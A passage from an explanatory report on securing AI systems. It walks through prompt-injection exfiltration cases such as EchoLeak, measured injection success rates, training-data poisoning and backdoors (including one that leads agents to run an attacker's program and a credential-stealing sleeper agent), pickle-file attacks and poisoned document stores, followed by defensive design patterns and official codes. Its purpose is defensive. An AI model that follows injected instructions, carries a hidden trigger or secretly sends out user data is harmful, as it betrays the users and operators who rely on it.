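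He also points to the history of SQL injection. People first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases. Better defaults then made the flaw rare. He fears that companies will build language models into most of their software just as carelessly, and that this time there will be no complete fix to adopt later.

His argument applies to models that read everything as one sequence, as today's language models do. It does not rule out a different kind of model with a real boundary.

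### EchoLeak

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal a company's data by sending one email. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the target company and can't query Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot about something else, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions lead Copilot to put confidential details in its answer, in a form that makes the employee's software send them to an outside server without the employee clicking anything.

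Microsoft had three defences. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule blocked contact with unapproved websites. The researchers found a gap in each. The browser rule, for instance, allowed contact with one of Microsoft's own services, which could pass a request on to the attacker.

Each defence checked the text or its destination for something bad, but none prevented a stranger's email from influencing an assistant that could read confidential files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal material, partly by tagging the outside text and telling the model never to follow commands inside the tags. That should help, but the model might fail to follow this instruction too, so the separation is weaker than in a database.

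Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and knew of no customers who had been attacked this way. EchoLeak is evidence that such a theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that criminals had carried one out.

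Customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix, but for about four months before that, they had been using a product with a serious flaw that they did not know about and could not have patched.

Similar flaws appeared before and after it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that a researcher found in the same product in February 2024, which let an attacker steal data only if the user clicked a link. In June 2025, researchers reported that a hidden instruction in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send out the contents of a user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August. A year later, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported new data-theft attacks by researchers on Microsoft 365 Copilot and the chatbot Grok.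 Grok's developer had known of its flaw since June, but the chatbot was still leaking data in August.

### How often injection works on current models

Measured attack success rates have fallen a long way since late 2025. The results below cover models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, from VentureBeat, and from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The tests differ, so rates can be compared only within a single test.

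| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan | 1; 10; 100 | 4.7%; 33.6%; 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Writing code | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no extra safeguards | 1; 200 | 17.8%; 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
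| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | A later Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | The same later test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect injection | One overall score | 2.87% | Cross |

The setting in which a model works can affect its resistance to attack more than the choice of model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when writing code, but when it operated a screen, most attackers who could keep trying succeeded. A buyer can therefore learn little about a model's security in one kind of work from its attack success rate in another.

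Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 4.7% per attempt, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures for Opus 4.5 were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that in some scenarios the attack fails however often it is repeated. But 63% is far above 4.7%, and someone attacking the distributor's agent could easily send a hundred emails.

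Much of the recent improvement comes from training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models, because those models had already reached the top of the common tests. OpenAI trained the attacker together with a group of defending models, which resembles adversarial training with a language model searching for the worst input. The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, failed a direct injection test one-sixth as often as a model four months older. In October, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

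Anthropic's models have also improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

A score of zero does not rule out successful attacks. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that Opus 5 will meet, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded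 in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

Longer tasks may also expose weaknesses that short tests miss. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider tested. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in such findings, but they are consistent with Rehberger's result.

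Buyers can't easily compare providers. VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents for mid-2026 models and found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of work and showed how the results changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of work, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

The falling rates are a real gain, and they make the easiest attacks much less worthwhile. They don't overturn David C's argument, because training makes prompt injection rarer but not impossible. In June 2026, after one system had withstood 6,000 attempts, the software developer Simon Willison also accepted that training had made attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage (Willison, 2026). The distributor's agent is such a system for as long as its work orders can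 reach a repair crew without a person checking them, so the tools it can use matter as much as the model's score.

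## Attacks on training: poisoned data and tampered components

An attacker who tampers with the training data or the model file can change the model's weights, which adversarial inputs and prompt injections leave unchanged. The attacker may be able to poison the data without a break-in, because developers collect much of it from websites where anyone can add content.

### How bad examples change a model

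A training program can't distinguish poisoned examples from legitimate ones. It works through the data in batches and adjusts each weight according to the average effect of the examples in the batch, so a poisoned example counts as much as any other.

Suppose the electricity distributor's forecasting model learns from 1,000 records of one district on cold weekday evenings, when demand was always about 10 megawatts. If the records have identical inputs and training minimises the squared error, the model forecasts their average demand. An attacker who replaces 50 records with false readings of 5 megawatts lowers the forecast only to 9.75 megawatts. Lowering it to 9 would take 200 false records. Reducing accuracy in this way therefore requires falsifying a sizeable share of the data.

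A backdoor can need far less poisoned data. Suppose the 50 false records also contain a rare meter status code that no honest record has. The model can then fit all the data by forecasting 10 megawatts normally and 5 when the code appears. Tests on ordinary records would not reveal the backdoor, and the attacker can send the code on any day they choose. The 950 honest records do little to correct this, because none of them shows the true demand when the code is present. The number of poisoned records may therefore matter more than their share.

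### Buying part of a dataset

Much early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, investigated whether an outsider could do so. The makers of many large image collections publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Some addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Anyone can buy such a domain and replace the picture at the listed address, while the caption in the list stays the same.

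One of these collections, LAION-400M, lists about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of them, about 40,000 images, for roughly $60 a year. They bought some expired domains from ten collections and, without serving any altered pictures, logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a model give a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials.

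Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia made twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even after an editor had removed it from the website. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower.

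### Why 250 documents matter

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of a language model's training text. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, found that when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, three of four kinds of attack survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned data an attack needs should be measured as a percentage of the training set. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models generally received more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary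 text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is more random. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant that the output had visibly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

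A fixed count is more alarming than a fixed percentage because a larger training set no longer makes the attack harder. The 13-billion-weight model learned from 260 billion tokens. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of them, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, compared with about 7,000 for the smallest model. With a fixed count, the attacker needs the same 250 documents for either model, and the developer of the larger one collects text from more places where an attacker could plant them.

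The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results have important limits. In the main experiment, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which could make a service useless but would not let an attacker steal a password. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the experiments did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training.

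Anthropic has argued that publishing the finding helps defenders more than attackers. In its view, the hard part for an attacker was always getting text into the training set, since anyone sure of placing one page could make it longer. Defenders can also inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method.

Getting text in is difficult but possible, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They estimated how often a comment planted on a random web page would reach a training set. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives

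0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, only about 6,500 of which would have comments. An automated program could do this. But the planted comments were far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, averaging fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them might not create a backdoor. The estimate also relies on simulated posts and one public set of filters, and some websites may block automated comments.

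### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text that included some poisoned data, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

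They poisoned 0.1% of the text and tried each test prompt 32 times. The largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

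A backdoor planted in web text can therefore cause a harmful action, but the experiment does not show that 250 documents are enough. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 20% for a similar model trained with all 500,000. They trained only one model with 2,500, so the 1.4% figure is uncertain. Even a rate that low could help an attacker who can place the trigger where many agents will read it.

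It is also unclear how the danger changes with model size. In the experiment with file paths, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. But when Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another, later training on clean data removed more of that preference from larger models. At 1.3 billion weights, the poisoned model then differed from an unpoisoned one by only 2.6 percentage points. The results may differ because ordinary training examples can correct a general preference but rarely contain a secret trigger.

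### False medical facts

An attacker who wants to change a model's ordinary answers on one subject does not need a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers at New York University added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%.

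The usual medical tests did not identify the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the university's health system. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. A hospital that chose a model by its exam scores could therefore buy a poisoned one without noticing.

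The New York researchers also built a program that compares a model's answers with a database of medical facts. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such a program depends on a correct, up-to-date database, but it doesn't need access to the model's training data.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data, instead of diluting it as a developer might expect.

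Researchers instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers in prompts that included the name Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on those replies never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, in response to prompts that didn't mention Michael. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

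Earlier research had shown that a model can pass a habit to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated data. The new research showed that clean data could activate the habit. Training on the poisoned data alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

The effect also occurred in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke's team trained it on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and wrongly labelled 7. The network then misread 9.8% of other marked digits as 7s. Adding 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

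The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the trigger with the same task, so training can't separate their effects. Clean examples show the task without the trigger or the bad behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the best predictor of that behaviour. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for *L*, the share of the habit that the model picks up:

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)]

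*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 0.03 when there are 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises *L* to 0.76 if they closely match the poisoned task, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated (*q* = 0).

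A company that tested the 5,000 number lists separately would have found them harmless, so it also needs to test the model trained on the full mixture. The evidence comes from small models and from poison the researchers made themselves. They did not test the effect in a language model's initial training, where the data is much more varied.

### Tampered downloads and unsafe files

Most companies that use AI build on models, datasets and software libraries that others made. These components form the machine-learning supply chain, and an attacker can tamper with any of them before a company downloads it.

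*SilentCall* (2026) describes a downloadable agent that its creators deliberately fine-tuned to steal login details. When the system date is in 2026, the agent makes an extra call to a software tool and sends the details out. The user sees the usual reply, so someone who checked only the agent's answers would miss the theft. Cleaning the input doesn't help unless the defender knows the date is the trigger.

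Attackers can also plant backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change how a larger model behaves, for example to make it better at medical questions. Developers share and combine adapters, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that a malicious one can keep its backdoor after someone merges it with harmless ones.

Attackers can also use a model file to compromise the computer that opens it. Many developers have saved models with pickle, a file format from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and an attacker can add instructions that run other programs. Opening the file may then give the attacker control of the computer before anyone has used the model. Lai and Spring warned about this hidden code in 2023. The newer safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of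 their layout, but those numbers may still contain a backdoor.

### Poisoned document stores

Many AI products search a store of documents before they answer. They typically convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, find the few documents that best match the question, and add their text to the prompt. An attacker who can add a document to the store can therefore change the answers without retraining the model.

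A large store offers little protection. A false document may make up about a fifth of the retrieved material if it is one of five the program retrieves, even if the store holds a million others. A forged manual in the electricity distributor's store could give its maintenance agent the wrong procedure for isolating a cable. The manual need not contain a hidden command, so a filter for prompt injection might miss it.

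*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents, hidden instructions in the material they read are often a more urgent problem than poisoned training data. It recommends checking where retrieved content came from. Damage from hidden instructions is also easier to repair than damage from poisoned training data, because the owner can delete a bad document as soon as someone finds it.

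### What the defences miss

A provenance record lists where each component or piece of data came from and who has changed it. Developers need to start the record when they first collect the data, because reconstructing it later may be impossible. If a source proves malicious, the record shows which models used it. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and flagging comments that appear between the data collector's visits. The main weakness is that a reputable source can also contain poisoned data, as the Wikipedia attack showed.

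A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. After the 2023 study, the makers of six image collections published hashes so that users could reject swapped pictures. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million.

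Hashes suit model files better, since a publisher has no reason to change a released file. The user must get the hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit, or check a digital signature that identifies the publisher. Neither method detects a backdoor that was already in the model at release.

Filters remove suspicious text before training, and they work best on crude attacks. When Graf and colleagues automatically rewrote web text, this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The poisoned text that produced malicious commands was even harder to filter because much of it was ordinary prose. If a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, a filter also has to be nearly perfect. One that caught 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250.

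Filters that check each example separately can also miss the effect of combining poisoned and clean data. Clarke's team suggests removing features that reveal which source an example came from, such as a distinctive template. In their German experiment, removing names from all examples eliminated the backdoor. They have not tested the method as a general defence, and a developer may not know which feature to remove.

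Trigger searches examine the finished model instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It was tested only on models with up to 14 billion weights, so its performance on the largest models is unknown.

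Finding an approximate trigger may still help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose real trigger was a deployment marker. None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but an investigator who saw them would know where to look.

Retraining removes a backdoor only if the developer can find and exclude the poisoned data. Additional training on clean data is less reliable. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made models switch from English to German. The malicious-command backdoor, however, survived three stages of clean training.

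Because none of these methods can guarantee a clean model, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Their attack works only if the agent can download and run a program, whatever the trigger. Restricting that permission would stop the attack, but it would not prevent a medical model from giving false advice.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

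Carlini and colleagues checked two image collections for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison training data. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, and found no malicious cases. For LAION-400M, they could inspect only a sample of the domains with altered images, so they could not rule out an attack.

There is better evidence that propaganda has entered training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. It found that the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly trying to influence language models.

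Most of those pages appeared too late to be in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model DFRLab tested, so the researchers instead gave it the opening sentence of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. It could not reproduce material from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages.

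DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The test shows that the model memorised a piece of propaganda, but not that it repeats the claim when people ask ordinary questions. The test also does not show that RT published the article to influence AI, because RT writes for human readers too.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using web data to plant a working backdoor in a widely used language model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor may do nothing noticeable until someone uses the trigger, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of commercial models. A developer that found a backdoor might not disclose it, and it is unclear whether an unused one would be a reportable incident under NIS2.

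## How to design and build an AI system to be secure

No known method can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors or that it will ignore every instruction hidden in an email. A company that builds an AI system therefore has to design the rest of the system so that a compromised model can do little damage. The company makes the most important choices before anyone writes code, beginning with whether to use a model at all.

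### The official codes and their legal force

Three voluntary documents cover these choices, and each draws on earlier ones. The NCSC and CISA led the first, the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, in November 2023. CISA described its contents as recommendations and said 23 cybersecurity organisations had put their names to it. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called them common-sense suggestions that mostly repeat long-held security rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), quotes their reason for focusing on providers, which is that users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to deal with the risks themselves.

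In 2025 the British government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which is also voluntary. It sets expectations for developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control what data a system may use. ETSI turned this material into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* names the 2023 guidelines and the British code as the standard's two foundations. The specification has 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

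An organisation that claims to meet the standard must follow the provisions that use "shall", while those that use "should" are recommendations. For example, the standard requires a developer to document how it obtained public training data, but only recommends recording the web address and date of each page. A developer could therefore meet the standard and still be unable to trace a poisoned page.

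National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard. That deadline did not oblige AI companies to do anything. Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no associated directive or regulation, and a separate draft, prEN 18282, is meant to support the AI Act. A company can still bind a supplier to the ETSI standard by writing it into a contract, which is probably the best way for the electricity distributor to use it.

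### Whether to use a model at all

Before deciding to create an AI system, developers and deployers that follow the ETSI standard must write down the problem they want to solve and the security risks of solving it with AI. CISA and partner agencies give stricter advice for computers that monitor or control physical machinery. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), they tell operators to check first whether an established technology already meets the need.

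The guidance illustrates this with an imaginary company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing a product, the company sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It also requires false alarms to be rare.

Because equipment failures are uncommon, false alarms can make a system useless even if it looks accurate. Suppose the distributor monitors 10,000 transformers, ten of which will fail next month. A model catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones. That produces about 200 false alarms, so only about 4% of all alarms are real, and engineers may start to ignore them. For this reason, CISA recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of true ones.

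The distributor has a good case for its forecasting model, since nobody can write a rule that predicts demand. Its case for the maintenance agent is weaker, because contractors could report faults on a web form with fixed fields, and an ordinary program could turn each form into a draft work order. A hidden instruction would have no effect, because no language model would read it. But contractors would have to fill in forms instead of sending emails, and staff would have to search the manuals themselves. If the distributor decides that the time saved justifies the agent, it should record that reasoning, because the later safeguards will use up some of that time.

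### Which data and base model to trust

A company can train its own model, download one or pay to use one that a provider hosts. Training gives the most control over the data but is realistic only for small models such as the distributor's forecaster. A downloaded model keeps the company's documents in-house and never changes without warning, but the company needs its own computers and specialists to run it. A hosted model needs less of both, but the provider receives whatever the company sends to the model.

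ETSI requires a risk assessment for any outside component. A company that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, add safeguards and share the justification with the system's users. Companies must also rerun the evaluations of any released model they intend to use, instead of relying on published scores. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. These checks should catch a swapped file or a model that performs worse than its publisher claims, but they take time and will not reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

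For hosted models, most of the protection has to come from the contract. CISA advises operators to find out where the model runs, whether the supplier will train on their data, and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. Operators should also be able to switch off AI features, and the supplier should tell them if it finds that the AI can give improper advice. A small customer may have little power to negotiate these terms.

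CISA also advises against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. It singles out network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents, because they remain useful to an attacker for years, whereas a voltage reading is soon out of date. The distributor's agent needs the record of the transformer it is working on, but not a map of the whole network.

### What the system may read and do

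The ETSI standard allows an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job, and requires the risk of each to be assessed. Assessing permissions one at a time is not enough, because permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that can only find and move files. An injected instruction could make it find confidential files and put them on a public network drive.

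Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that every agent run its actions in a sandbox, a closed environment with only the connections it needs, and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. The sandbox makes the agent only slightly less useful. Confirmation reduces usefulness more, and it protects less than it seems to because tired people approve things without reading them. Even an attentive user may miss confidential data that an attacker has encoded in an email as invisible characters.

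ETSI partly addresses this weakness by requiring a company that counts human oversight as a safeguard to build technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, the distributor could build a screen that shows the engineer the original fault report and the affected customers beside the proposed order, with the details taken from the company's own records instead of the agent's summary.

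### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent able to do any task can be reliably secure while it depends on today's language models. They propose limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. This protection holds even if an injected instruction completely fools the model, so it does not depend on attacks succeeding less often against recent models.

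They describe six design patterns that apply the rule to different degrees. The strictest is the action selector, in which the model turns a user's request into one choice from a fixed list, such as "send the customer a link to their last order". The model never sees the result, so text in the company's files cannot influence it. However, the designers have to foresee every useful request, and the model cannot summarise the results.

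The plan-then-execute pattern lets an agent do more. For example, a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the agent commits to reading today's entries and then sending an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the address, but it can alter what the email says. The agent also cannot change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

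The map-reduce pattern suits large collections of documents. To find this month's invoices, for example, the system gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which may answer only yes or no. Another part of the system then collects the files marked yes. A malicious file can cause the model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats the other files. The pattern needs a model call for every file, and it fails when a task requires comparing the full text of several documents.

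Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then give the instruction "send the message to the address under this label" without receiving the address, which the software inserts just before the message is sent. An attacker can still supply a false address, so the system needs a separate check on what is stored under the label.

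Context minimisation defends against malicious instructions from the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system first turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. Deleting them removes the instruction from the model's context, but may also remove details that would have made the reply more helpful.

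### Code-then-execute and CaMeL

The remaining pattern, code-then-execute, extends the dual-model idea. For each request, the privileged model writes a short program that calls the tools and the quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, as their example. CaMeL makes explicit the order of the steps and the path each piece of data takes between them.

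In the distributor's case, a planner might ask the agent to draft an inspection order for the equipment named in fault report 4817. The privileged model would see only that request and write something like this:

```
report = read_fault_report(4817)
number = quarantined_model("Find the equipment number", report)
draft_work_order(number, task="inspect")
```

Suppose an attacker has hidden a sentence in the report telling the agent to disconnect the line to a hospital. The quarantined model reads the sentence and may follow it, but it has no tools, so the worst it can do is return the wrong equipment number. The task remains "inspect" because that word came from the planner's request, and the attacker cannot add a step to a program that already exists. The result is a draft order to inspect the wrong equipment, which wastes a crew's time but does not disconnect anyone.

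The program also shows that the equipment number came from outside text, so ordinary software can apply a rule to it. For example, the rule could require the number to be in the equipment register and belong to the district where the fault occurred. A person reviewing the order would need to check only that number instead of everything the agent had read.

This protection makes the agent less useful, because the privileged model cannot read the report and so cannot choose a different task if the problem is more serious than the planner thought. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found the same difficulty with an agent that answers questions from a database. Once the model could no longer see the results, it could not judge whether they were enough to answer the question. The pattern suits work whose steps a user can state in advance, but is a poor fit for open-ended investigation.

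None of this makes an answer's content trustworthy. A forged manual could still lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong safety procedure. A user who pastes an attacker's text into their own request also exposes the privileged model to it. The evidence for the patterns is mainly reasoning about ten example applications. It supports the claim that certain attacks become impossible by design, but it is weaker evidence of how often users would find the restrictions intolerable.

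### What the maintenance agent may do

CISA's guidance on industrial equipment answers most of the remaining questions about the distributor's agent. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. The advice therefore applies even when nobody is attacking the system.

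The agent cannot operate switches, but a repair crew will act on an order to disconnect equipment. Issuing that order is therefore a safety decision, and an engineer has to make it.

The guidance also affects where the agent runs. It places language models mainly on a company's business network, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machinery. Data should travel out of the control network through a one-way transfer, so that an intruder who takes over the AI system gains no path back in. CISA's example of a predictive maintenance system has read-only access and produces recommendations. The distributor's agent goes further because it also writes orders and buys parts, so each power needs its own limit:

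| Power | Limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read emails, fault reports and manuals | Only through a quarantined model | More model calls, and some context lost |
| Read equipment records | Only for the equipment in the current job | The agent cannot look for patterns across the network |
| Draft work orders | Allowed | Little |
| Issue orders for inspections | Allowed after automatic checks against the register | Some wasted visits |
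| Issue orders to disconnect equipment | Only after an engineer approves | Staff time and delay |
| Declare equipment safe to touch | Never; the crew tests it | None beyond existing practice |
| Order parts | From approved suppliers, below a spending limit | Unusual parts take longer |
| Send email outside the company | Fixed templates only | Less helpful replies |
| Reach the control network | Never; the network sends out copies of its data | The data are slightly out of date |

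Separating inspections from disconnections keeps the time spent on approval manageable. If the agent drafted 200 orders a day and an engineer spent three minutes on each, the checks would take ten hours. If only 20 involved disconnecting equipment, the engineer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. The reviews would also be more careful, and so offer more protection than rushed approval, which offers little.

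CISA wants operators to record an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise an investigator could not tell whether the system or a planner had issued an order. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may forget how to work without it. The guidance is voluntary, but a distributor that ignored it would struggle to explain why after an accident.

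### Guarding the weights

Limits on an agent's tools protect the company that uses the model, but they do not stop a thief from copying the model itself. A thief with a copy could remove its safeguards and use it unobserved. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known plan for preventing this theft.
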